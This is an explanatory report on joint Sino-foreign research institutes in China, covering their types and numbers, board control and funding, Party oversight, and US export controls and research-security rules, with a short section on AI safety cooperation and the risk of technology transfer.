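# Joint Sino-foreign research institutes: AI safety cooperation and technology transfer

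## What is a joint Sino-foreign research institute?

A joint Sino-foreign research institute, or joint institute for short, is a teaching or research body in China that a Chinese institution and a foreign one have set up together. Joint institutes range from universities with their own campuses, professors and laboratories to single bachelor's courses that a provincial Chinese university offers with a partner in Australia or Hungary. Single courses far outnumber everything else, so most joint institutes teach and do little research, despite the name.

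*外国名校排队来中国建校，录取率比本部还低* (听风译码, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces the form back to 1986, when Nanjing University and Johns Hopkins University opened a centre for Chinese and American studies in Nanjing. In 2003 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first regulations specifically for such ventures. In September 2004 the University of Nottingham and Zhejiang Wanli University opened the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, the first joint venture with the legal standing of an independent campus, to 254 students in temporary rooms. Liverpool, New York University (NYU) and Duke followed with other Chinese partners. Permission was hard to get in those years. According to one press account, 25 Australian universities applied for licences and failed in 2011 alone.

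### From whole campuses to single courses

*中外合作办学是“低分捷径”吗？* (央视新闻, 2026), a guide for school-leavers from the state broadcaster CCTV, lists the three types of teaching venture that China recognises: joint universities, institutes inside Chinese universities and joint degree programmes. Joint laboratories, which admit no students, are a fourth kind of venture.

A joint university is a separate legal person with its own admissions code, and its professors do research as well as teach. NYU founded NYU Shanghai with East China Normal University. *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), by staff of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which has led the American campaign against joint institutes, put NYU Shanghai's enrolment at over 2,000 and listed computer science, data science and electronic engineering among its NYU degrees. Duke Kunshan University, which Duke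 runs with Wuhan University, teaches data science and AI. Moscow State University and the Beijing Institute of Technology opened Shenzhen MSU–BIT University in 2017, where a faculty of computational mathematics and cybernetics teaches in Russian. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in Suzhou added an AI degree in 2025. The CCTV reporters found its students working on robots in a laboratory for "embodied" AI (AI that controls a physical body), and described mixed teams from computing, business and design building AI products there.

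An institute inside a Chinese university has no separate legal existence, and the host runs it as one of its colleges. Examples were the Tsinghua–Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, the Georgia Tech Shenzhen Institute with Tianjin University, and the University of Michigan's joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Their activities vary widely. The Houston International Institute at Dalian Maritime University teaches 1,200 students towards University of Houston bachelor's degrees in mechanical, civil and electrical engineering, while Berkeley's institute trained graduate students through research. The graduate school that Monash University runs with Southeast University in Suzhou also has no undergraduates. The partners planned for 350 master's and 150 doctoral students a year, with information technology among the doctoral fields and a research institute attached.

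A Chinese host university can replace its foreign partner. The University of Michigan has ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which now has approval for a technology college with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to the Shanghai government's *Two new colleges established in Shanghai, enrolling students this year* (2026), the college plans to take 750 undergraduates a year and grow to 5,000 students.

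A joint degree programme covers one subject. Virginia Tech offers a bachelor's degree in big data management and applications with Xidian University, an electronics university in Xi'an. Drexel has a computer science programme with Lanzhou University, and the State University of New York at Albany has one in software engineering with the Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Research is not part of these programmes' purpose. In a "4+0" programme, students spend all four years in China and the foreign partner sends teachers. In a "3+1" programme, they spend one year at the foreign partner's own campus.

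Contact between the Chinese and foreign sides of such courses can be limited. For *高校中外合作办学质量保障与发展策略研究*, 席 and 钞 (2026) surveyed teachers and managers of joint institutes at 125 Chinese universities. About 39 per cent of respondents reported that foreign teachers were too few or did not stay, and a quarter said that Chinese and foreign teachers worked together too little. Foreign staff with families tended to go home because their spouses and schoolchildren found the move hard. The sample leans towards programmes, the most common form, so it is a poor guide to institutions like NYU Shanghai.

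A joint laboratory or research centre brings researchers together but does not admit its own students. NYU and East China Normal University have one for physics at NYU Shanghai, and the Select Committee's staff traced work on quantum computing to it. The Chinese Ministry of Education approves schooling, so its figures do not include laboratories that enrol no students.

Two other arrangements are easy to confuse with a joint institute. Foreign companies have run AI laboratories in China without a university partner. Since 2023, Germany's Bielefeld University of Applied Sciences has also had permission to run a campus on the island of Hainan on its own, under rules that apply only there.

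### How many there are

The ministry publishes no consolidated list, so totals vary by source. The official figures that CCTV reported for June 2026 are well above those compiled for December 2025 by Hurun, a company best known for its lists of rich people (陈, 2026, *《2026胡润百学·中国中外合作办学机构排行榜》发布*).

| Kind | Official, June 2026 (央视新闻) | Hurun, December 2025 (陈) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint universities | 11 | 13 |
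| Institutes inside Chinese universities | nearly 400 | 228 |
| Joint degree programmes | over 1,300 | 994 |
| All | over 1,700 | 1,235 |

Hurun's total is lower than the official one, even though Hurun included partners from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, which probably explains its two extra universities. A large round of approvals in May 2026 accounts for less than half of the gap. The official total is better to use, and the British Council, which promotes British education abroad, gives the same figure. It also reports that nearly a million students are enrolled and more than two million have graduated. Over 94,000 students in mainland China are studying for British qualifications.

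The sector is growing fast. Staff at the Australian embassy in Beijing counted 86 new institutes and 133 new programmes in the May 2026 round, up from 45 and 69 in May 2025. They extracted the figures by hand from the ministry's data for the Australian Department of Education's *University-level transnational education (TNE) approvals in China, May 2026* (2026). British universities received 49 of the 219 approvals, Italian ones 17 and Russian ones 16. American universities received 15, including five institutes, while others were leaving under pressure from Congress. Of the Australian approvals, 40 to 45 per cent were in digital and information technology, including an AI degree that Southern Cross University will teach with Dalian University to 120 students a year. The ministry also closes programmes and institutions. It earlier ended 234 of 2,342, about a tenth, according to ICEF Monitor's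 *China announces the closure of more than 200 TNE programmes*.

The Select Committee's main list names 21 joint institutes that its staff considered "highest-risk", out of what they called thousands in operation. By September 2025, eight had closed and 13 were still open. The 21 are little more than 1% of the official total of 1,700, but this doesn't show that the rest are low-risk, because the committee looked only at American partners and nobody cleared the institutes it left out. Its staff also counted nearly 150 American partnerships with Chinese bodies linked to the military or the defence industry, and described more than fifty of them, including Virginia Tech's with Xidian.

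The staff compiled that longer list by scoring the Chinese partner on such things as defence laboratories, licences for classified research and supervision by a defence agency, regardless of the subject of the course. The list therefore includes an accounting degree that Bryant University offers with the Beijing Institute of Technology, a nursing master's from the University of California, San Francisco, and a programme in English. A place on it is evidence about the host university, but much weaker evidence about what anyone there teaches or learns.

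### What each side wanted

The Chinese state wants foreign teaching in the subjects it considers strategic. In *中外合作办学怎么看？如何选？*, a report for the official *China Education Daily*, 欧 (2026) wrote that 71 per cent of joint institutes offer science, engineering, agriculture or medicine, and named AI, aerospace and biomedicine as fields the state strongly backs. The current five-year plan invites strong foreign universities of science and engineering to China, according to *中外合作办学提速扩围，国际高校押注中国未来* (2026), published by the state media outlet 中国侨网. 听风译码 more bluntly ties the new approvals to industries where foreign suppliers have China "by the throat", a stock phrase for technologies that China cannot yet make for itself. Mass demand also matters, as the number of Chinese of college age will peak around 2032 and good university places are scarce in some provinces.

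Chinese cities want graduates, but by 听风译码's count, about half of the 27 with economies above a trillion yuan have no university from the "985" group, the state's traditional elite. Shenzhen, one of the richest, has fewer than 200,000 students. Importing a good university takes a few years rather than the decades needed to found one, which helps to explain why Shenzhen put 2.04 billion yuan (about $318 million) into MSU–BIT. The return is uncertain. About one in six of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool's graduates, some 8,000 of more than 50,000, have stayed in Suzhou.

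Much of the appeal for foreign universities is money. Chinese students pay high fees, and fewer of them now go abroad. The United States had 265,900 in 2024/25, down 28.6 per cent from the peak. England's university regulator has warned that 124 institutions, 45 per cent of the total, could run deficits in 2025/26. The British lead in new approvals fits this explanation, though Chinese state media also favour it because it casts China as the rescuer. The Select Committee's staff wrote that universities present the income as "budget relief, prestige, global engagement". Money is a weaker explanation for an expensive campus like NYU Shanghai, where prestige and a foothold in China probably counted for more.

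Students can get a foreign degree without moving abroad. Four years of tuition at NYU Shanghai come to about 860,000 yuan, a little more than a single year in New York with living expenses. Most families still cannot afford that, and a public Chinese university charges only 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a year. Some applicants also hope to enter a famous university with a lower exam score, though the gap in required scores has narrowed and at some universities has closed. These universities attract foreign students too. For autumn 2026, Duke Kunshan received 8,006 international applications, 38 per cent of them from the United States, for 165 places.

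### Technology transfer and AI safety

Technology transfer is the passing of knowledge, data, software, equipment or skill that lets the recipient do something it could not do before, or do it sooner. By that definition, a good course in machine learning is technology transfer, and the Chinese government openly wants such transfer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China hosts 373 cooperative educational institutions, programs offering postgraduate degrees or higher* (2026) that joint education is moving from "knowledge transfer" to joint innovation and the incubation of research results. If that happens, more joint institutes will do research, and the old defence that they only teach will apply to fewer of them.

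American lawmakers worry most about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Much of AI is dual-use. Software that finds cars in traffic footage, for example, can also find army trucks in drone footage. Military-civil fusion, the Chinese strategy of tying civilian research and industry to the armed forces so that advances in one serve the other, adds to their concern. Some writers stretch the term. *The Middle Kingdom Meets Higher Education* (2021), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, applies it even to Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture.

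The case is stronger where the host university does defence work. In an October 2024 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) urged the University of Michigan to end its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The committee said that China's defence-industry agency has supervised the university since 2016 and that the university has military-aligned laboratories. Students at the joint institute might never enter those laboratories, but the university that houses them also runs the institute under Chinese law.

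AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes testing what a system can do, alignment (getting it to pursue the aims its makers intend), monitoring it in use, and verification (here, checking that others keep to agreed limits). Capability is what a system can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. Safety research and capability research are hard to separate in practice. To learn whether a model could help a criminal break into a bank's network, testers have to draw out its best hacking, and the same methods would help someone who wanted to use the model for hacking. Alignment has the same problem, since a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to both a hospital and an army.

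Researchers in the two countries could have good reason to share AI safety research, because an accident with a powerful system in one country could harm people in the other. A joint institute would let them work together in person for years and train students who would use the methods in their own careers. The same features would also make it a good channel for transferring AI capabilities. The question is whether people in a joint institute could share what keeps AI systems from doing serious harm without also giving the Chinese host, or the army the host may serve, abilities it would otherwise have lacked or gained later.

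## Who controls and pays for a joint institute?

The Chinese state must approve every joint institute that teaches, and Chinese members must hold at least half the seats on its board. Where figures have been published, Chinese public money has covered nearly all the costs. The foreign university keeps control of its degree and often has a large say over teaching. How much the Communist Party directs the rest depends a good deal on whether the institute is a separate legal entity or a college of a Chinese university.

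### Approval and the board

The basic law is the Chinese State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Chinese-Foreign Cooperation* (2003), which the council amended in 2013 and 2019. Under both the original and the opening articles of the revised text, *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Sino-foreign Cooperative Education* (2019), joint institutes are to serve mainly Chinese citizens and train people for "China's socialist construction". They may not offer religious, military, police or political schooling.

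The Ministry of Education decides whether to approve any joint institute that teaches at bachelor's level or above. Partners can first ask for permission to prepare the institute, and the ministry has 45 days to answer. The partners then have three years to prepare, during which they may not enrol students. Before the ministry grants a permit, a committee of experts evaluates the plan. The partners must also submit their cooperation agreement, their articles of association and the names of the first board members.

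Supervision after approval is looser. In *以高水平制度供给 推动中外合作办学提质增效*, an article for *China Education Daily*, 吴 (2026) complains that the ministry's implementing rules oblige institutes to do little more than inspect themselves once a year. The rules set no procedure for checking or publishing the self-inspection reports. 吴 also wants clearer approval criteria and a right of appeal, because officials now have wide discretion over who gets in. A foreign university therefore depends most on the ministry's good will when it first applies and whenever it later wants permission for something new.

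The board hires and dismisses the president, approves the budget, sets staff numbers and pay, and decides whether to close the institute. An institute without legal personality has a "joint managerial committee" with the same powers. Article 21 requires at least half of the members to be Chinese. If one partner takes the chair, the other gets the vice-chair.

The House Select Committee on the CCP describes joint institutes as run by Chinese-majority boards. The law allows an even split, but Chinese majorities do seem to be normal. According to 环球网, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, the Chinese ministry's own research centre studied the nine joint universities that existed at the time and found more Chinese than foreign board members. Six of the boards had a Chinese chair and two had a foreign one.

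Documents in the Select Committee's files list the board seats at two institutes that have since lost their American partners. At the Georgia Tech Shenzhen Institute, Georgia Tech and Tianjin University had three seats each, and the Shenzhen city government had two. At the Tsinghua–Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, each university had four seats and the city had three. In both cases the city, which paid, could cast the deciding votes if the universities disagreed.

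Article 24 requires two-thirds of all members to agree before a board can appoint or dismiss the president, change the articles of association, adopt a development plan, or merge or close the institute. Chinese members had five of the eight votes at Georgia Tech Shenzhen and seven of the eleven at Tsinghua–Berkeley, just short of two-thirds both times. If the boards followed the statutory rule, the Chinese side needed at least one American vote for any of those decisions. The annual budget is not on the list, so a simple majority could pass it, and thereby shape what the institute does from year to year, unless the institute's own articles set a higher bar.

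### The president, the degree and the curriculum

Under Article 25, the president must be a Chinese citizen, live in China, have experience in education and "love the motherland". The 2003 text also required official approval of the appointment, but the State Council has since dropped that step, according to a *China Daily* report carried in the British Council's *Changes open door for international education cooperation*. The president's legal powers are wide and cover hiring and dismissing staff, organising teaching and research, and running the institute day to day.

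Partners can divide the work differently in practice. At NYU Shanghai, the Chinese chancellor works alongside a vice chancellor from the American side. Tong Shijun, who became chancellor in 2020, had taught and held administrative posts at East China Normal University, the Chinese partner, for nearly two decades. Jeffrey Lehman, then vice chancellor, told a congressional committee in 2015 that NYU had made it a condition of creating the campus that its administrators have "absolute control over the school's curriculum, faculty, teaching style, and operations", according to Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper.

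The foreign university's best protection is probably its degree. Under Article 34, a foreign certificate awarded in China must be identical to the one the university awards at home. Professors at the home university therefore have a reason to care about standards in China, and the university can threaten to withdraw its name. The university also has to send some of its own teachers to China.

Foreign courses and textbooks are welcome, especially in subjects "urgently needed in China". The institute must report them to the authorities "for the record" but doesn't need permission to use them. Article 30 also requires courses on the constitution, law, civic ethics and basic facts about China. Bachelor's places count towards the national enrolment plan, so the foreign partner can't admit as many students as it likes.

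### The Party organisation

Separate rules set out the Communist Party's role. In state universities the Party committee leads and the president works under it, according to the Party's regulation on its organisations in universities (2021). Each college has its own Party organisation, which must discuss staffing and the direction of teaching before the college's joint meeting of Party and administrative leaders considers them. It also vets hiring, course design, textbooks and academic events on political grounds, and staff Party branches do the same for colleagues up for promotion.

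The regulation covers state-run universities. Georgia Tech Shenzhen was tied to this system through Tianjin University, a state university, and Article 23 of the institute's articles of association provided for a Party committee. An American dean there might never have met resistance over a circuits textbook, but a Chinese colleague in the same organisation had a formal duty to check the political content of textbooks and answered to superiors outside the joint committee.

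NYU Shanghai is a separate legal person, and the 2021 regulation does not clearly apply to it. The nearest equivalent is the State Council's revised rules on private schools (2021). Article 4 of those rules requires private schools to uphold the Party's leadership, and says Party organisations within them "take part in" major decisions and supervise how the school carries them out. These rules may bind joint universities, since the 2003 Regulations name the private-education law among their foundations, but this is an inference. Taking part in decisions is a weaker role than leading, and Article 4 does not require each new teacher to be vetted.

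Informal ties may matter as much as the rules. The ministry's researchers reported that Party work at the joint universities was going smoothly, with the "understanding and respect" of the foreign partners. But only four of the 15 university leaders they interviewed were foreign, and a ministry study was unlikely to report friction. Administrators and professors of Wuhan University also hold posts at Duke Kunshan, according to a letter to Duke's president from the House Committee on Education and Workforce (2025). The committee sees this as a way for Wuhan to steer research, but the letter gives no example of Wuhan imposing a research project, and most university partnerships in any country use shared appointments.

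### Who pays

Georgia Tech Shenzhen is the clearest case of the Chinese side paying. The Select Committee's staff put the institute's start-up funding at over $8.5 million and Georgia Tech's contribution at $28,000. The $8.5 million covers only the Shenzhen city government's share, a special fund of $7 million and a further $1.6 million to get started. Tianjin University added $1.54 million, so Georgia Tech put in less than 0.3% of the total. The College Fix, a conservative American site that covers universities, reported that the institute's vice provost, Yves Berthelot, told the news site Global Atlanta that the Chinese government was "paying for everything", meaning land, funding and running subsidies.

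Tsinghua–Berkeley cost far more. Shenzhen committed $52 million in 2014 and raised that to at least $220 million by 2018, and Tsinghua contributed $19 million. These are commitments, so actual spending may have been lower. They are of the same order as the $318 million Shenzhen put into its joint university with Moscow State, which suggests the city was funding universities in general and had no special plan for American ones.

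These two institutes are not unusual in relying on Chinese money. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed 12 American universities with degree-granting ventures in China. Most told the GAO that the Chinese side had provided land, buildings or the use of a campus.

Chinese law lets a partner contribute money, land, equipment or intellectual property. Intellectual property normally cannot exceed a third of a partner's contribution, but the cap does not apply to a foreign university invited by the ministry or a provincial government. A well-known university that receives such an invitation can therefore contribute mainly its courses and methods.

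The Select Committee also gives a much larger figure. American universities still running joint institutes have reported about $680 million in gifts and contracts from Chinese sources under US disclosure rules. The committee's staff acknowledge that much of this may be unrelated to the institutes. They also found that some universities had reported late or not at all, so the true total could be higher. Because the figure covers money going to the home universities, it is little help in working out what a campus in China costs or who pays for it.

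In return for its funding, Shenzhen got the board seats described above. Georgia Tech's agreement also stipulated that the money "may not be used for anti-governmental activities against the People's Republic of China". The clause seems unlikely to affect an engineering course, but it could cause problems for a seminar on Chinese politics, since the Chinese side would have a strong say in what counts as anti-governmental.

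It is harder to show that the funder chose the research fields. Tsinghua–Berkeley worked on smart grids, sensors, lasers and photonic chips, and the committee's staff point out that China's five-year plans list the same technologies. A city spending $220 million surely had preferences about the research. But Berkeley's engineers were already strong in these fields and would probably have wanted to work on them anywhere, so the overlap alone doesn't show who chose them.

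### Who owns the inventions

The Regulations require partners to submit an agreement that states how long they will cooperate and how they will settle disputes. They don't list ownership of inventions among the required terms, so it is left to contracts, which universities seldom publish. By default under China's Patent Law, an invention made as part of someone's job belongs to the employer. An institute inside a Chinese university has no legal personality, so the employer would ordinarily be the host university. If a visiting American professor stays on the payroll at home, both universities could have a claim to the same invention, which is a good reason to agree on ownership in advance.

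A subsidiary of Tongfang, a technology company tied to Tsinghua, signed a $19 million research agreement with the Tsinghua–Berkeley institute. In return it received "priority conversion of intellectual property rights" arising there, apparently the first chance to turn inventions into products. Tongfang also had a seat on the institute's industrial advisory board, and the chairman of one of its subsidiaries was co-vice chairman.

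This kind of priority doesn't give the sponsor ownership, and companies that sponsor research at American universities often negotiate a first option on a licence. This contract is unusual because several subsidiaries of the sponsor, Tongfang, are registered suppliers to the Chinese military. A home university worried about where its professors' work ends up would learn more from contracts like this one than from the partnership's founding agreement.

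None of this matters much at an institute that only teaches. Georgia Tech defended its institute on that ground, Macau Daily Times reported. It said the work in Shenzhen was education, not research, and called the committee's claims "unsubstantiated".

### Is the Party in control?

The Select Committee's 2025 report describes joint institutes as "under the thumb of the CCP". As evidence, it cites their boards and funding, along with compulsory political courses and military training.

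Political courses are compulsory even at institutes without a Chinese partner. Foreign universities that run their own campuses on Hainan, where they may teach only science, engineering, agriculture or medicine, can choose their students and set their own academic rules. But they must still teach the constitution, law, civic morality and national conditions, as 王 and 周 (2026) explain in *为境外高校来华独立办学立规*. The courses are therefore poor evidence that the Party runs a particular institute.

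The two authors want the state to go further by vetting staff who join sensitive research, applying data-security law to data science and AI work according to its subject and use, and reviewing online courses as it does textbooks. Chinese commentators worry about the people and ideas that foreign partners bring into China, while American commentators worry about the technology those partners leave there.

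Chinese policy also encourages teachers to work political content into ordinary subjects. In a survey by 席 and 钞 of staff at 125 universities, about 26 per cent said that their institution was actively reforming joint courses in this way, and 54 per cent chose a lukewarm middle answer. About 30 per cent thought that combining political content with the foreign curriculum worked well. Staff have strong reasons to give a loyal answer, so the real share is unlikely to be higher.

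The committee's 2025 report uses photographs from Duke Kunshan's website, which show students in uniform practising hand-to-hand combat and shooting, as evidence that the university is preparing young people to fight Americans. The campus also has a chapter of the Communist Youth League. But new Chinese undergraduates do military training throughout China, including literature students at colleges with no foreign partner. Duke may reasonably dislike seeing its name beside the photographs, but they are almost worthless as evidence about who decides what Duke Kunshan's laboratories study. The committee has a somewhat better point about Michigan's former institute in Shanghai, where it says some of the required political coursework served the army's training goals, although that requirement also applied to students and not to research.

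NYU Shanghai has supplied the most useful evidence by describing its position in two opposite ways, each suited to its audience. Lehman claimed "absolute control" before Congress in 2015. Five years later, in a case before the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the university sought to show that American employment law did not apply to it. It argued that Chinese law "prohibits a foreign entity from having control of a Chinese academic institution", and that its chancellor had to be Chinese. Both descriptions can be roughly true if NYU runs the teaching by agreement while the law leaves the final say with a Chinese institution. On that reading, NYU has control for as long as the Chinese side keeps to the agreement, which is less than Lehman claimed. When the committee named the university again in 2025, its spokesperson told the student paper that it was too early to draw conclusions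 and did not answer the specific charges.

Evidence on academic freedom is mixed. In 2016, students and teachers generally told the GAO's auditors that they could study and teach what they liked, though the auditors also recorded internet censorship and self-censorship. Those interviews took place before the Party's 2021 regulation. In 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong, NYU Shanghai teachers said they had to "self-censor". Critics also objected to an unlisted course, held over the 2018–19 winter break, that they considered pro-government. Sarah McLaughlin, who studies free expression at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American campaign group, told the student paper that local law will always conflict with a university's promises of free speech. She thinks universities should warn students and staff about the risks of political expression and of research that the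 local government dislikes.

It is fair to say that the Party formally controls an institute inside a state university, because it leads the host and has a duty to vet teachers and textbooks. "Control" is too strong a word for a joint university like NYU Shanghai, where the Chinese side can block a great deal and Chinese law limits what people can safely say, but the foreign partner appears to run most of the teaching. The committee's 2025 report documents powers, courses and drills, but has much less on how anyone has used the powers. It describes no case in which a Party secretary overruled a foreign dean on an appointment or a research project, and such a case would be far stronger evidence than the photographs.

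## What do export controls and research security rules forbid?

American law allows universities to run joint institutes in China but restricts certain transfers and uses of money. Export controls require a licence to transfer certain goods, software and technology to certain places or people, whoever funds the work. Research security rules bind people who hold federal grants, and can apply even when the work is harmless and public. A professor can therefore obey every export rule and still put a grant at risk. China also controls what leaves the country, and the staff of a joint institute have to obey both governments.

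### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most dual-use items. Weapons come under separate, stricter rules. The regulations define "technology" as the information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as a chip design or the settings for a furnace. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most everyday goods can go to China without a licence, but advanced AI chips and the know-how for making them require one.

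The controls still apply to American items after they leave the United States. If the University of Nottingham wanted to send servers with advanced American chips to Ningbo, it would need the same US licence that Duke would need to send them to Kunshan.

Export controls also apply on American campuses. If a professor in California shares controlled chip-making know-how with a Chinese doctoral student, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". A conversation, a shared file or a close look at a machine can each count. The rule does not cover students who are American citizens or permanent residents. Students can usually operate a controlled machine, because running it seldom reveals how to build one. Sharing the same know-how at a joint institute in China is an ordinary export.

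The Entity List adds restrictions on named recipients. For most listed universities, an exporter needs a licence for anything the regulations cover, including goods that anyone else in China could buy freely, and the bureau usually presumes refusal. Tianjin University, Georgia Tech's former partner in Shenzhen, has been on the list since December 2020. The listing also covers any institute inside the university, but it does not automatically extend to a joint university that a listed parent helped to found. An American may still teach, meet or write with someone from a listed university if nothing they share falls under the regulations.

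In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended that rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of measures against 16 American organisations, which it had placed on its own export control list in April 2025, by two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Xinhua attributes the extension to the latest round of trade talks. The American notice gives no reason, but the matching dates suggest that both suspensions depend on the same bargain.

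If the rule returns, a start-up half owned by a listed university would need the same licences as the university. The effect on joint universities is harder to predict, because a non-profit university may have no shares.

### Research meant for publication

The regulations exempt fundamental research, which covers most academic work. The exemption goes back to a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. It applies to results that researchers would ordinarily publish and share widely, provided they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. Software and technology that come from such research and that the team intends to publish need no licence, even if they would otherwise be sensitive or the partner is listed.

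The exemption does not cover physical goods, so a joint institute can publish the design of a sensor but may need a licence to ship the sensor itself. It also does not cover controlled material that someone brings into the project. A company's confidential chip design, for example, stays controlled even if a university uses it in open research. The exemption still applies if a sponsor briefly reviews a paper to protect its own secrets or file a patent, but not if the sponsor can veto publication.

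The exemption also lapses when researchers keep a result to themselves, and AI safety researchers have good reasons to keep some results secret. Once a test's questions are public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less meaningful. A test of hacking ability may also contain attacks that work. But withholding such material brings it under export controls, so a team may need a licence to share it with its own partners. Published results face the fewest restrictions, even though the armed forces that the controls are meant to hold back can read them.

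### Chips, remote computing and model weights

Advanced AI chips are among the most tightly controlled goods a joint institute might want. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), they need a licence when they go to any organisation that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, including that organisation's overseas branches. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. Among other conditions, the recipient must show adequate security and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. A joint institute now has some chance of approval, but the home university still cannot send it a server containing these chips without a licence.

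Renting the same chips over the internet was legal for years, so a Chinese researcher could use an American-built machine that nobody could lawfully ship to Beijing. The bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

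A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network are counted together. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

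A joint institute testing models would seldom need that much. If it did, it would be unclear whether the restriction applied, because Morrison Foerster describes the restricted customers as "companies", while Wiley Rein uses the broader word "entity", which would clearly include a Chinese university. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and remove its safeguards. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first control on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control. Unpublished weights still fall under the general regulations, so sending them to a party on the Entity List needs a licence. The regulations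 do not cover weights that developers have published for anyone to download.

### What federal funders forbid

Research funders now restrict research that export law exempts. The most important instrument is the Section 1286 list, which the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, updated on 23 July 2026 to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them in mainland China. *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* states that the Pentagon may no longer fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution or its equipment. The ban, which started in the 2026 fiscal year, also covers the institution's employees.

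The update added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities. The Pentagon said it had confirmed that every institution on the list engages in activities that make misuse of American-funded research more likely, but Frontado (2026), in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*, notes that it gave no details of the evidence against any of them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the Pentagon is right to consider these institutions risky.

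The list has some odd results for joint institutes. It includes Moscow State and the Beijing Institute of Technology, the two parents of Shenzhen MSU–BIT University. It also includes Xidian, where Virginia Tech has its big data degree, and Xi'an Jiaotong, the Chinese parent of Liverpool's joint university in Suzhou. Wuhan University and East China Normal University, the partners of Duke and NYU, are not on it. At Tsinghua, the list covers only the Center for International Security and Strategy, whose scholars have discussed military AI with American experts for years. The ban applies to funded research, so it would not stop an American from attending those discussions, but Pentagon grants could not pay for a joint study with the centre.

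The list does not name the Liverpool joint university itself, but a professor who also worked for Xi'an Jiaotong would still count as an employee of a listed institution. The document also names Chinese government programmes for recruiting scientists, known as talent programmes, that the Pentagon considers a threat. One is the Pearl River programme of Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen.

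The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic computer science, is adopting a similar policy. It previously weighed risks case by case, according to Quaggin (2026), *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. On 8 July 2026 it announced a ban on using its money for collaboration with organisations on 12 government lists. Senior people on a grant also may not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept research support from one during the grant, according to a notice from Ohio State University. The NSF began applying the restrictions before the 2027 fiscal year, which started in October, and planned to implement them fully in that year, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*.

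UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, warns its staff that the lists are based on different laws and do not all forbid the same things. For example, a university on the Section 1286 list is not automatically on the Entity List. The NSF policy treats the lists alike, so a listing made for one purpose now has consequences for another.

The White House budget office wants to go further. In May 2026 it proposed new rules for all federal grants and modelled them on the Wolf Amendment, which bars scientists from spending NASA money on bilateral work with China. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments, according to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), and at least 88 per cent of the 50,000 that *The Washington Post* analysed opposed it. Many commenters objected to the power it would give political appointees over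 grants, so the comments don't measure opinion on restricting work with China.

Congress blocked OMB's proposed grants rule until 11 December 2026 through a stopgap spending law. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). In mid-November, the American Institute of Biological Sciences was still urging its supporters to write to Congress for an extension (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026).

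The dispute is largely about whether open research can be a security risk. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, thinks it obvious that public money should not pay for work with institutions the government considers dangerous. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist, told China Daily that security is "a nonissue" for most university research, since Stanford forbids classified work on campus and publishes its results. He also said that Chinese laboratories lead the world in many aspects of making and measuring quantum materials, so Americans would lose knowledge too if collaboration ended. The argument from publication is strong for papers but weaker for the skill a doctoral student picks up over three years in a laboratory, most of which never appears in print.

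### The bills in Congress

The SAFE Research Act, which Moolenaar sponsored, would have been the harshest of these measures. The House of Representatives attached it to the annual defence bill that it passed in September 2025. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who, in the previous five years, had worked with people from institutions under the influence of a "foreign adversary", even if the work was lawful and uncontroversial at the time. Joint research, co-authorship and the supervision of some foreign graduate students would all have counted. After universities and scientists protested, negotiators left the act out of the final defence law that December.

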